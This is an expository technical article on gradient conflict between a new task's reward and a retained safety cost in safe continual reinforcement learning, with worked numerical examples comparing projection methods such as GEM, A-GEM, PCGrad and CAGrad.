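# Gradient conflict between new-task rewards and old safety costs in shared networks

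## How learning a new task can break an old safety limit

Gradient conflict occurs when two training objectives share the weights of one neural network and the small weight change that improves one objective fastest makes the other worse. Researchers have studied it mostly in networks that learn several tasks. It also arises in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a score for doing its task well, while keeping down a separate cost that counts unsafe events. An agent that has learned to keep its cost below a limit on one task may stop doing so when the same weights are trained for reward on another. Conflict between the new reward and the old cost is one explanation.

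Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, produced such a loss of safety in a very small setting, a four-by-four grid representing a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The agent earns a reward for crossing the lake to a goal. After training on one layout, it never fell in. They then trained the same network on a second layout with the holes elsewhere, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and no safeguard for the first layout. The agent reached the new goal in every run. Back on the old layout, it avoided the holes in only 10% of episodes on average over ten runs. It still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where some move was unsafe, but its path evidently ran through the others. Anisimov and colleagues recorded safety rates and rewards but not gradients, so the experiment does not show what caused the loss.

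### Costs, limits and sequences of tasks

A policy is the rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation, here a neural network with weights θ. At every time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and draws an action from the policy. The environment then returns a new state, a reward and a cost. Write J_r(θ) for the total reward that the policy earns in expectation and J_c(θ) for the expected total cost, with later steps usually counting for a little less than earlier ones. The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action). The aim in it is to

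maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ d,

where d is the limit.

The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some bad episodes. The average also covers only the situations that the policy reaches. Anisimov and colleagues built a second grid world, in which the agent collects good apples and should avoid poisoned ones. After plain training on a new layout, the agent would choose unsafely in 7% of the old layout's risky situations. When it returned to the old layout, its route avoided those situations and it never took a poisoned apple, so an expected cost would not have shown the change.

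Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, extend the model to tasks that arrive one after another. While the agent trains on task τ, its policy should earn as much reward on τ as possible. On every earlier task it must still earn within a tolerance ε of the best it achieved there, and its cost must stay within the limit on all tasks so far:

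J_c^κ(θ) ≤ d^κ for every earlier task κ, and for τ itself.

(Their version requires this from every starting state, but the arguments below need it only on average over starting states.) A retained cost is a cost from an earlier task that must still stay within its limit. The definition lets each task have its own costs and limits, whereas the precursor paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), assumed one safety constraint for all tasks. Coursey and colleagues also assume that tasks change abruptly, that the agent knows when they change, and that an occasional violation is tolerable. In their robot experiments, cost rose when the task changed, even where what counted as safe stayed the same.

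An agent can meet the condition on old rewards and still fail the one on old costs. For example, a robot might remember how to close a drawer but forget to avoid knocking over the mug in front of it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) concludes that checks after an update should cover previous operating conditions as well as current ones.

The idea of learning many tasks under safety constraints goes back at least to Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), who tried it on simple dynamical systems and a quadrotor in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*. Most constrained methods since then treat one task at a time. Constrained policy optimization, for example, keeps expected cost near its limit during training, but Anisimov and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not extend to a task the policy is no longer training on.

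### The first-order rule

The gradient of a function of the weights is the vector of its slopes, one per weight. It points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. We write g_new for the gradient of the new task's expected reward and g_cost for the gradient of the retained cost. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

If one weight moves by a small amount, the retained cost changes by roughly that amount times the slope for that weight. For small moves the contributions of all the weights add up, so a move Δ changes the cost by about ⟨g_cost, Δ⟩. Plain training on the new task takes a step of size η along g_new, which means Δ = η g_new. Hence

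change in old cost ≈ η ⟨g_new, g_cost⟩,

change in new reward ≈ η ⟨g_new, g_new⟩ = η ‖g_new‖²,

where ‖g_new‖ is the length of g_new. The reward term is never negative. The cost term can have either sign. If it is positive, a small step for reward also raises the old cost, and that is gradient conflict. If it is negative, training on the new task happens to make the old one safer.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and the same sign for a reward and a cost on one task. The derivation requires only that both depend on the same weights, so the reward and the cost can come from different tasks.

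Other papers use the opposite sign convention. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses the direction that lowers risk, which corresponds to −g_cost, so conflict is a negative inner product. Conflict is also negative in the older literature on supervised learning, where both vectors are gradients of losses that training reduces. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used the inner product to test, with little computation, whether an update would hurt earlier tasks. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) called a positive inner product between loss gradients "transfer" and a negative one "interference". Below, g_cost points toward higher cost and conflict is a positive inner product.

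The inner product mixes the angle between the gradients with their lengths. Dividing by the lengths leaves the cosine similarity,

cos φ = ⟨g_new, g_cost⟩ / (‖g_new‖ ‖g_cost‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle φ. Hao and colleagues use it, with their sign, as a conflict score. It makes runs with different gradient scales comparable, but it does not give the size of the harm. The cost rises by η ‖g_new‖ ‖g_cost‖ cos φ, so a cosine of 0.1 between two long gradients can do more damage than a cosine of 0.9 between two short ones.

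A few authors also use "conflict" for something outside weight space. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies it to directions in action space, to choose how the agent explores. A result about one kind of conflict may not apply to the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has only two weights, with g_new = (3, 4) and g_cost = (1, 0), so the old cost depends, to first order, only on the first weight. The old cost is 24, its limit is 25, and the step size is η = 0.1.

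One step along g_new adds 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = 2.5 to the new reward and 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 4 × 0) = 0.3 to the old cost. The gradients have lengths 5 and 1, so their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. After three steps the cost is 24.9. The fourth step raises it to 25.2, which is over the limit, but the new task's reward includes no penalty for exceeding it.

The simplest remedy is to subtract from g_new the part that lies along g_cost:

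g_new − (⟨g_new, g_cost⟩ / ‖g_cost‖²) g_cost = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

This operation projects (3, 4) to (0, 4), the nearest vector with no first-order effect on the cost. A step along (0, 4) adds 0.1 × (3 × 0 + 4 × 4) = 1.6 to the reward and leaves the cost at 24.

| Steps | Reward gained along (3, 4) | Old cost | Reward gained along (0, 4) | Old cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 24.3 | 1.6 | 24.0 |
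| 2 | 5.0 | 24.6 | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 4.8 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 24.0 |

The projection removes 0.9 of every 2.5 units of reward, or 36%. The fraction lost always equals the square of the cosine, because the gain after projection is η ‖g_new‖² (1 − cos² φ). Removing the conflict therefore loses only 1% of the reward at a cosine of 0.1, but 81% at 0.9. When the two gradients point the same way, the projected gradient is zero.

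This arithmetic keeps both gradients constant for four steps. Real gradients change as the weights move, and the faster they change (the greater the curvature), the sooner a measurement at the starting point becomes outdated. Larger steps increase the error, because the part the first-order rule omits grows with the square of the step size. Sampling noise adds further error, because training estimates the gradients from a limited number of episodes. Hao and colleagues prove that their corrected update improves reward and risk together, but only for exact gradients and a sufficiently small step.

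### Shared weights and slack

A weight contributes to the inner product only if its entry is nonzero in both gradients. In the example, all the conflict comes from the first weight. If the new task had used only the second, g_new would have been (0, 4) and no projection would have been needed. Riemer and colleagues note that when two examples use entirely separate sets of weights, the inner product of their gradients is zero, so learning one can neither damage nor help the other. They add that the potential for both is greatest when the examples use all the same weights.

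Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks in sequence, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes over each task's data, a single shared network ended at an average accuracy of 43%, and its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by 40 percentage points since it first learned them. Twenty separate, smaller networks lost essentially no accuracy on earlier tasks and ended at 67%. A single shared network trained on all the tasks shuffled together reached 89%, so sharing weights helped only when training continued to include the old data. The experiment measured classification accuracy rather than safety costs, but the mechanism is the same whichever quantity the old gradient comes from.

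Tasks still share weights even when the network's input identifies the current task. The frozen-lake agent's input included a marker for the current layout, but the agent still lost its safe behaviour on the first layout.

Gradient conflict breaks a limit only after it uses up the slack, the distance between the current cost and the limit. The example began with a slack of 1, enough for three steps. If the old cost had started at 5 instead of 24, the same two gradients would have needed 67 steps to cross the limit, and the new task might have been finished by then. As Fan and colleagues remark, two policies with similar gradient directions can have very different slack, so the angle between gradients alone doesn't show how close a policy is to a violation.

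Removing conflict while the cost is well below its limit reduces reward. In the example, three plain steps gain 7.5 in reward and three projected steps gain 4.8. The difference of 2.7 in reward corresponds to a difference of 0.9 in cost, or three units of reward per unit of cost. Fan and colleagues derive the same rate in general form, ⟨g_new, g_cost⟩ / ‖g_cost‖² in the notation used here, and argue that a method that stays far inside the limit gives up reward it could safely have gained.

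An agent may have very little slack when it starts a new task. Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward would break the limit d, then every best policy within the limit has a cost of exactly d. Suppose one of these best safe policies had some slack. Mixing in a small share of a reward-maximising policy would raise reward and cost in proportion to that share. A small enough share would keep the cost within the limit and earn more reward, so the original policy could not have been the best. An agent that has learned its old task very well may therefore begin the next one at its old limit, where even weak conflict is enough to break it.

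The theorem applies to exact optima, which trained policies often don't reach. On a simulated navigation task, Fan and colleagues found that two existing methods settled well inside the safety limit, while their own method, designed to seek the boundary, stayed close to it. The slack a policy has when it starts a new task therefore depends on how it learned the old one, and cautious training on the old task may protect the policy later for reasons unrelated to gradient angles.

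### Estimating the gradient of an old cost

For a cost on the current task, g_cost takes little extra work to estimate, because each batch of experience contains costs as well as rewards. Hao and colleagues, for instance, compute the reward and cost gradients from the same batch. For each action the agent took, the calculation multiplies the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely by how much more cost follows from that action than from the policy's average choice in that state. The average of these products estimates the cost gradient.

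The average for a retained cost must cover the old-task states that the current policy would visit. An agent training on the new task collects no such states. It also needs to estimate the slack, which is the gap between the old cost and its limit, but it can't measure the old cost's current value from new-task data.

A simulator of the old task solves most of this problem. Researchers can run the current weights in it from time to time and treat the old cost like a current one. This takes extra computation, and the estimate is only as good as the simulator. If nobody has modelled a physical robot's old surroundings, researchers have to rely on stored data.

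Stored data work well in supervised learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato keep some examples from each old task and recompute their loss gradient with the current weights at every update, assuming the stored examples are representative. A stored picture of a rotated digit remains a fair sample of its task however the network changes. But in reinforcement learning the policy determines which states occur, so stored states may stop being representative. An agent whose policy has changed may enter squares of the frozen lake that it never entered before, and these are missing from the store. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), on learning from fixed datasets, estimates a policy's cost by averaging over randomly drawn stored states, and explicitly assumes that they are distributed closely enough to the target distribution. For a retained cost, that assumption is reasonable just after the switch of tasks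 but becomes less so with every update.

Anisimov and colleagues call this a circular dependency. They avoid it by listing every state in the old task where some action is unsafe, along with the safe actions in that state. The list does not depend on any policy, but it requires a finite number of states and a rule that labels the dangerous actions. Grid worlds meet both requirements, but most robots do not.

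Storing old data can help even when the store is imperfect. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on a four-stage task, starting from a policy that already knew the last two stages. While the arm practised the first stages, it forgot the later ones, which it was not yet reaching, and it ended up no better than an arm that learned from scratch. When they added a penalty for departing from the original policy on stored states, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. They measured success, not safety, and their penalty preserves the policy's behaviour without estimating any cost gradient, but the stored states evidently still contained the information the arm needed. Keeping old experience in the training data also helped. That method suits algorithms that can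 learn from experience gathered by earlier policies, but it does not transfer simply to PPO, which relies on fresh experience.

Using gradients from stored data directly has worked less well. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, included A-GEM, a relative of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method that needs less computation and compares each update with a gradient from stored examples. A-GEM performed poorly at every setting tested, with 100,000 stored samples per task and comparison batches of up to 1,024 samples. The benchmark's developers suspected that the problem lay in how they handled the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward. They also conjectured that gradients in reinforcement learning are too noisy for the comparison to be reliable.

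A small error is enough for that, as the worked example illustrates. Suppose the estimate of g_cost from the stored data is (0.8, −0.6), while the true value is (1, 0). The estimate has the right length but its direction is off by about 37 degrees. Its inner product with g_new is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so a test for conflict comes out negative, the projection changes nothing, and the fourth step still takes the old cost to 25.2.

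## Gradient surgery: removing the conflicting part of an update

Gradient surgery changes a gradient before the optimiser uses it, so that a step for one objective does less harm to another. The projection in the worked example, which turned (3, 4) into (0, 4), is one-sided because it changes only the new task's update, not the old cost's gradient. This form comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. Multi-task learning, where a network trains on all its tasks at once, usually uses a two-sided form, which treats the two objectives equally by removing the conflicting part from each gradient and then adding the results.

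### Gradient Episodic Memory

The method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato called Gradient Episodic Memory, or GEM, starts from a condition on losses. While the network learns task t, its loss on the stored examples of each earlier task k must not exceed the value it had when training on task t began:

ℓ(θ, M_k) ≤ ℓ(θ_{t−1}, M_k) for every k < t,

where M_k is the set of examples stored from task k and θ_{t−1} stands for the weights at the end of the previous task. The old loss may fall, so learning a new task can still improve performance on old ones.

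Lopez-Paz and Ranzato replace this condition with a test on each step. If no step raises an old loss, that loss can never exceed its starting value, and for small steps the first-order rule predicts whether it will rise. In the language of rewards and costs, GEM looks for the update v that is nearest to g_new and satisfies

⟨v, g_k⟩ ≤ 0 for every old cost k,

where g_k is the gradient of cost k. If g_new already meets the condition, GEM leaves it unchanged. If there is only one old cost and g_new conflicts with it, the answer is the projection from the worked example. The reason is geometric. Changing g_new in a direction perpendicular to g_cost adds distance without affecting the inner product, so the nearest acceptable update has the form g_new − α g_cost. The smallest α that brings the inner product down to zero is ⟨g_new, g_cost⟩ / ‖g_cost‖².

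With several old tasks, subtracting one gradient changes the inner products with the others, so GEM has to find all the multipliers together by solving a quadratic program. In its direct form, the program has one unknown per weight, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's image classification network had 1,109,240 weights. But the solution is always g_new minus some non-negative multiple of each old gradient, so GEM can solve for just one unknown per old task. They also found that adding a small constant to every multiplier helped, which moves the update further toward lowering the old losses.

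On the rotated digits, with five passes per task, GEM matched the accuracy of training on all the tasks shuffled together. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2 percentage points, far less than with plain training. Increasing the memory from 200 to 5,120 examples raised accuracy from 49% to 65% on 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

GEM's condition differs from a cost limit because it compares the old loss only with its past value. Suppose an old cost is 5 and its limit is 25. GEM blocks every step that would raise the cost, even though it is 20 below the limit. If the cost is 26, GEM allows it to stay there, even though it is above the limit.

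A projected step can also raise the old cost if that cost is curved. Suppose the old cost in the worked example also includes half the square of the second weight, which starts at zero. The cost's gradient at the start is still (1, 0), so the projected step is still 0.1 × (0, 4), but this step raises the cost by ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. The next step uses a fresh gradient, and the test doesn't account for the 0.08 already added. An agent with a slack of 1 can absorb many such errors, but one that starts at its limit, as a well-trained agent may, exceeds it on the first step.

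### A-GEM and the average of old costs

GEM needs a separate gradient for every old task at every step. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) replaced these with a single gradient, g_ref, computed on a random batch from the whole memory. The update v then has to satisfy only ⟨v, g_ref⟩ ≤ 0, so the one-line projection formula applies with g_ref in place of g_cost. A-GEM trained in 477 seconds on a sequence of digit tasks, compared with 3,442 for GEM, and in 449 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with 5,238. Chaudhry and colleagues put the speed-up at about 100 times, but these totals give factors of about 7 and 12. A-GEM's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 62.3%, compared with 61.2% for GEM and 42.9% for plain training.

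A-GEM's average can hide harm to a single task. As the number of old tasks grew, GEM's test failed at almost every training step, while A-GEM's failed much less often. Chaudhry and colleagues treat this as a gain in efficiency because each failure requires a projection. The two networks' weights changed differently during training, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but a likely reason for the gap is that benefits to some old tasks cancelled harm to others in the average.

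On the stored CIFAR-100 examples, the worst-affected old task lost 5 percentage points of accuracy with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. On test images outside the memory, the losses were 14 and 15 points. GEM's separate constraints therefore protected the stored examples much better but made almost no difference to unseen ones. Unseen situations are what count for a safety cost, and a bigger or better-chosen memory might matter more there than the choice between the two methods.

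Adding a second old cost to the worked example shows how the averaging goes wrong. Its gradient, (−1, 1), also conflicts with g_new = (3, 4). The average of the two cost gradients is (0, 0.5), so A-GEM projects (3, 4) to (3, 0).

| Method | Update | Change in reward | Change in first cost | Change in second cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | (3, 4) | +2.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| A-GEM | (3, 0) | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
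| GEM | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The A-GEM step keeps the average cost constant, but it raises the first cost exactly as fast as plain training does, so that cost still passes its limit of 25 on the fourth step. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) describes the same weakness in A-GEM, which allows an update to go against one old task if the old tasks benefit on average. GEM keeps both costs from rising here only by stopping, because every direction that raises the reward also raises at least one cost. Chaudhry and colleagues also note that GEM may block a step because of one task even when the step would lower the average old loss.

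They tried a compromise that checks one randomly chosen old task per step. It reached only 56.2% on CIFAR-100, worse than either method.

### PCGrad

The name "gradient surgery" comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, who introduced the two-sided method PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"). All tasks train together, and each has its own gradient, taken here as the direction that improves that task fastest. For a cost this is −g_cost, so conflict between two of these directions is a negative inner product. At each training step the algorithm works as follows:

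1. Compute the gradient of every task on the current batch.
2. Take one task, i, and go through the other tasks in random order. For each other task j, compute the inner product of task i's gradient, as altered so far, with task j's original gradient.
3. If the inner product is negative, subtract from task i's gradient the part that lies along task j's. This projects it onto the normal plane of task j's gradient, meaning the plane perpendicular to it. Otherwise leave it alone.
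4. Repeat this for every task i, add up the resulting gradients, and pass the sum to the optimiser.

In the original worked example, with one old cost, the two directions are (3, 4) for the reward and (−1, 0) for the cost. Their inner product is −3, so they conflict. Projecting the reward direction gives (0, 4), as before. Projecting the cost direction gives

(−1, 0) + (3/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.64, 0.48).

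The sum of the two projected directions is (−0.64, 4.48). With a step size of 0.1, it raises the reward by 1.6 and lowers the cost by 0.064. The sum of the original directions is (2, 4), which raises the reward by 2.2 but also raises the cost by 0.2. Adding the cost-lowering direction to the update is not enough to protect the cost, because the reward gradient is five times as long.

For any two conflicting objectives, each projected gradient is perpendicular to the other objective's original gradient, so it has no first-order effect on that objective. Each objective therefore improves by η ‖g‖² (1 − cos² φ), where g is its own gradient, regardless of the other gradient's length. If g_new were (30, 40), the plain sum would raise the cost by 2.9 per step, but PCGrad would still lower it by 0.064.

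Two-sided projection slows recovery when the old cost is already over its limit. A step along −g_cost alone would lower the cost by 0.1, but PCGrad removes the part of that step that would reduce the reward, so the cost falls about a third more slowly. When the two gradients do not conflict, PCGrad still adds −g_cost even if the cost is far below its limit, whereas GEM follows g_new.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad's update is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change from step to step. In the example, PCGrad's update is 1.12 g_new − 4 g_cost, the one-sided projection is g_new − 3 g_cost, and the plain sum is g_new − g_cost. Any weight below 3 on the cost, relative to the reward, lets the cost rise. Both projections are therefore rules for choosing a penalty weight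 at every step.

With three or more objectives, PCGrad no longer protects each of them even to first order, because a later projection can undo an earlier one. For the two old costs in the table, projecting (3, 4) against the first cost and then the second gives (2, 2), which raises the first cost again. The opposite order gives (0, 3.5), which raises the second. Adding the projected cost gradients does not fix this, because the final update still raises one of the two costs in every possible order. GEM, which handles all the constraints together, would leave the parameters unchanged.

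Shuffling the order at each step at least prevents the same task from always coming last. On the 50-task robot benchmark described below, Yu and colleagues found that a random order did significantly better than a fixed one.

### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues do not regard conflict as harmful in itself. If the aim is to lower the sum of several losses, the sum of their gradients gives the right direction, even when they conflict. In the worked example, if a unit of cost counts as much as a unit of reward, the plain sum improves the total by 2.0 per step, while PCGrad improves it by only 1.664.

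Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other, so that it dominates the sum, and the curvature is high. The gain on the dominant task then levels off sooner than the first-order rule predicts, and the harm to the other task grows faster. They call this combination of three conditions the "tragic triad" and illustrate it with two artificial losses of two weights, each shaped like a deep curved valley. Adam, a widely used optimiser, stalled at a point where all three conditions held.

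They also prove that one PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than one plain step would, under three requirements. The first combines conflict with unequal lengths. With both gradients taken as directions of improvement, it reads

cos φ ≤ −2 ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²).

The fraction on the right is 1 when the gradients are equally long and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge, so very unequal gradients meet this condition with only slight conflict. The worked example meets it, since −0.6 is below −10/26, or about −0.38. The theorem also requires a minimum curvature along the step. In the example, that minimum is 1.024 times the largest curvature the loss can have, so the theorem does not cover the example.

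The last requirement is a minimum step size, and it limits what the theorem establishes. Every step that long is so long that the plain update fails to lower the summed loss at all. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with a plain step that overshoots, for which a smaller learning rate would be another remedy. (Yu and colleagues also give conditions under which PCGrad wins with short steps, when the conflict is mild relative to the difference in length.)

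Yu and colleagues analyze PCGrad with short steps on two convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no separate local minima) whose summed gradient changes at a bounded rate. They prove that it either reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stops at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, because projection then removes both gradients entirely. Yu and colleagues expect noise in the gradient estimates to make exact opposition rare in practice. Kurin and colleagues show that the method stops at every such point even when the losses are not convex, as in neural networks.

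At the best policy within a binding safety limit, g_new and g_cost must point the same way, so raising the reward and lowering the cost require exactly opposite updates. Otherwise, a projected step could raise the reward without raising the cost. PCGrad correctly stops there, but because it doesn't use the limit d, it also stops at any other point where the two gradients line up, and the cost there may be far above or below d. CAGrad, a later method, has stronger convergence guarantees but needs more computation, according to *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025).

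### Results on robot tasks

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or inserting a peg. The MT10 version has 10 tasks and MT50 has 50. A single network had to learn all of them, with a code in its input identifying the current task. They used soft actor-critic, which trains a policy (the actor) and a critic on stored experience, and applied PCGrad to the gradients of both.

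With PCGrad, the network learned all 10 tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50. Without it, a single network learned fewer than half the tasks in each set, whether or not each task had its own output layer. Training a separate agent for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. Yu and colleagues also found that changing only the gradient's direction worked worse than the full method, and changing only its length worked much worse.

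To look for the triad directly, they trained a network on two tasks, reaching and pressing a button. Curvature was high throughout. When the gradients conflicted, the requirement on conflict and gradient length usually held until the network began to succeed at the second task, after which it held less often. This fits their account, but it is a correlation in one pair of tasks, and learning the second task might itself have changed the gradients.

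Kurin and colleagues questioned the baseline by training the same type of agent on the plain sum of the task losses, which needs no separate gradient for each task, with three ordinary measures to stabilise it. They enlarged the store of past experience to 4 million steps, penalised large weights in the policy network, and rescaled each task's rewards by their standard deviation when sampling, so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate. They used the same store and reward scaling for PCGrad and the other specialised methods, and tuned the weight penalty for those methods separately.

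None of the specialised methods significantly outperformed the plain sum, on either 10 or 50 tasks. PCGrad's average on MT50 was slightly higher, but the difference was within the uncertainty. A run on MT50 took about 15 hours with the plain sum and nine days with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues believe the weak baseline in Yu and colleagues' experiments lacked reward scaling. They also suspect that PCGrad's changing weights partly make up for unequal rewards. In the worked example, PCGrad in effect rescales the gradients, multiplying the short cost gradient by 4 and the long reward gradient by only 1.12.

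The methods may not be equal even though they did not differ significantly. Kurin and colleagues searched a limited range of settings, reused the MT10 settings on MT50, and scored each run by its best average success rate during training, not its final one. Their results do not rule out problems on which the plain sum does worse. Still, the earlier gap of more than half the tasks largely disappeared once the baseline improved, so removing conflict was evidently not necessary for good average performance on this benchmark.

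Their experiments on image tasks support the same conclusion. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to classify, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data as the plain sum and was no more accurate. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly as regularisers, which reduce overfitting to the training data. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' image experiments, PCGrad seemed to improve generalisation more than training speed, but in their reinforcement learning experiments it improved training itself.

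*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the choice of multi-task method was not the main factor. It compared PCGrad, CAGrad and five other methods on Meta-World tasks, rebuilt for fast simulation on graphics processors, and on 20 new obstacle-course tasks for a four-legged robot. Performance depended more on whether the underlying algorithm learned from fresh or stored experience. The paper also reports that gradient conflict affected mainly the critic. If so, some of PCGrad's benefit may come from better predictions of future reward rather than from less interference between behaviours. g_new and g_cost are both gradients of the policy, so conflict between them is separate from conflict in the critic.

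### Why a cost limit is different

All of these robot experiments averaged their scores over tasks of equal importance. An average success rate of 90% on MT10 could mean that every task succeeds nine times in ten, or that nine tasks always succeed and one always fails. If the failing task stood for a retained cost, the agent would exceed its safety limit and still score 90%. So the finding that the plain sum is good enough does not carry over to a constraint. In the worked example, the plain sum gives the better total but still takes the old cost over its limit, after five steps instead of three.

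The training conditions differed too. Yu et al. and Kurin et al. trained on every task throughout, with new experience from each, so neither PCGrad nor the plain sum was tested on the gradient of a task that the agent no longer trained on.

Kurin and colleagues' work suggests that a fairer comparison for safety is between projection and a well-chosen fixed penalty. In the example, the fixed update g_new − 3 g_cost is identical to the one-sided projection. Projection has an advantage only if the necessary weight changes during training. If g_new grew to (30, 40), the weight would have to be 30. Keeping that weight after g_new returned to (3, 4) would give the update (−27, 4), which lowers the reward by 6.5 per step to reduce a cost that may already be at a safe level. The Meta-World results do not establish how much the necessary weight varies in real training.

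A constraint also needs an order of priority, which PCGrad lacks. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* adds one by distinguishing a robot's task objectives from its regularisers, the auxiliary terms in its training signal, when it projects. SafeGrad, a method for fine-tuning language models, goes back to one-sided projection and alters only the new task's gradient. For a numerical limit, the condition on the update could include the slack:

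η ⟨v, g_cost⟩ ≤ d − J_c(θ).

With a cost of 24 and a limit of 25, this constraint allows the three plain steps in the example and then only a third of the cost increase in the fourth. If the cost is already over the limit, the right-hand side is negative, and the update must reduce the cost.

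## Conflict-averse updates with several rewards and constraints

PCGrad handles conflict between one pair of objectives at a time, whereas conflict-averse methods use all the gradients together to find a single update that does as well as possible for the worst-served objective. Most of them don't include explicit limits, but some methods from safe reinforcement learning handle both conflict and limits.

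### CAGrad

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, introduced CAGrad. Let g_1, …, g_K be the directions that improve each of K objectives fastest, so that a cost enters as −g_cost, and let g_0 be their average. CAGrad chooses the update v that solves

maximise over v the smallest of ⟨g_1, v⟩, …, ⟨g_K, v⟩, subject to ‖v − g_0‖ ≤ c ‖g_0‖.

The inner product ⟨g_i, v⟩ is the rate at which objective i improves. The constraint keeps v inside a ball around the average gradient, with a radius of c times that gradient's length.

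As with GEM, an equivalent dual problem has only one unknown per objective. Give each objective a non-negative weight w_i, let the weights add up to 1, and write g_w for the weighted sum of the gradients. CAGrad finds the weights that minimise

⟨g_w, g_0⟩ + c ‖g_0‖ ‖g_w‖

and then takes the update

v = g_0 + c ‖g_0‖ g_w / ‖g_w‖.

The update is therefore the average gradient plus a correction of fixed length, which points toward the objectives that the average gradient improves least. At c = 0 there is no correction, and CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent. As c grows without bound, the update's direction approaches that of MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm), an older method that uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients.

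In the worked example, the two directions are (3, 4) for the reward and (−1, 0) for the old cost, so their average g_0 is (1, 2), with a length of about 2.24. This average serves the cost worse than the reward, and the dual puts all the weight on the cost. CAGrad then shifts the update from (1, 2) by 2.24c in the direction (−1, 0), which lowers the cost.

| c | Update | Change in reward | Change in old cost |
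|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | +1.10 | +0.100 |
| 0.4 | (0.11, 2) | +0.83 | +0.011 |
| 0.5 | (−0.12, 2) | +0.76 | −0.012 |
| 0.9 | (−1.01, 2) | +0.50 | −0.101 |

With c = 0.5 the cost falls, but with c = 0.4 it rises, so an agent that starts at its cost limit exceeds it on the first step. The threshold for c is the cosine between g_0 and g_cost, which is about 0.447 here and changes during training. If g_new grew to (30, 40), the threshold would rise to 0.59, and a step with c = 0.5 would raise the cost by 0.21. With one reward and one cost, a c at least as large as the cosine between g_new and g_cost is always enough, but nobody knows that cosine before training starts. Liu and colleagues chose the c with the lowest average training loss, which was 0.4 on one image benchmark and 0.2 on another.

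Their convergence result concerns the average loss L_0. If c is below 1 and the step size α is small relative to the curvature, then

sum over all steps of ‖g_0‖² ≤ 2 (L_0 at the start − lowest possible L_0) / (α (1 − c²)).

Because v lies within c ‖g_0‖ of g_0, each step lowers the average loss by at least (α/2)(1 − c²) ‖g_0‖². The loss is bounded below, so the total reduction is finite and g_0 must shrink toward zero. A larger c weakens the guarantee, so at c = 0.9 the guaranteed reduction per step is only 19% of the one for gradient descent. For c of 1 or more, Liu and colleagues prove only that the method stops at Pareto-stationary points, where no small step improves every objective at once.

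The theorem also explains why CAGrad cannot enforce a limit. CAGrad treats safety as one objective among others and does not use the limit d. With one reward and one cost, g_0 is zero only where g_new equals g_cost, so a small increase in reward would bring an equal increase in cost. Optimizing the plain sum of the two objectives leads to the same kind of point. At the best policy within a binding limit, g_new is a multiple of g_cost that depends on the limit, and CAGrad ends there only if that multiple is 1.

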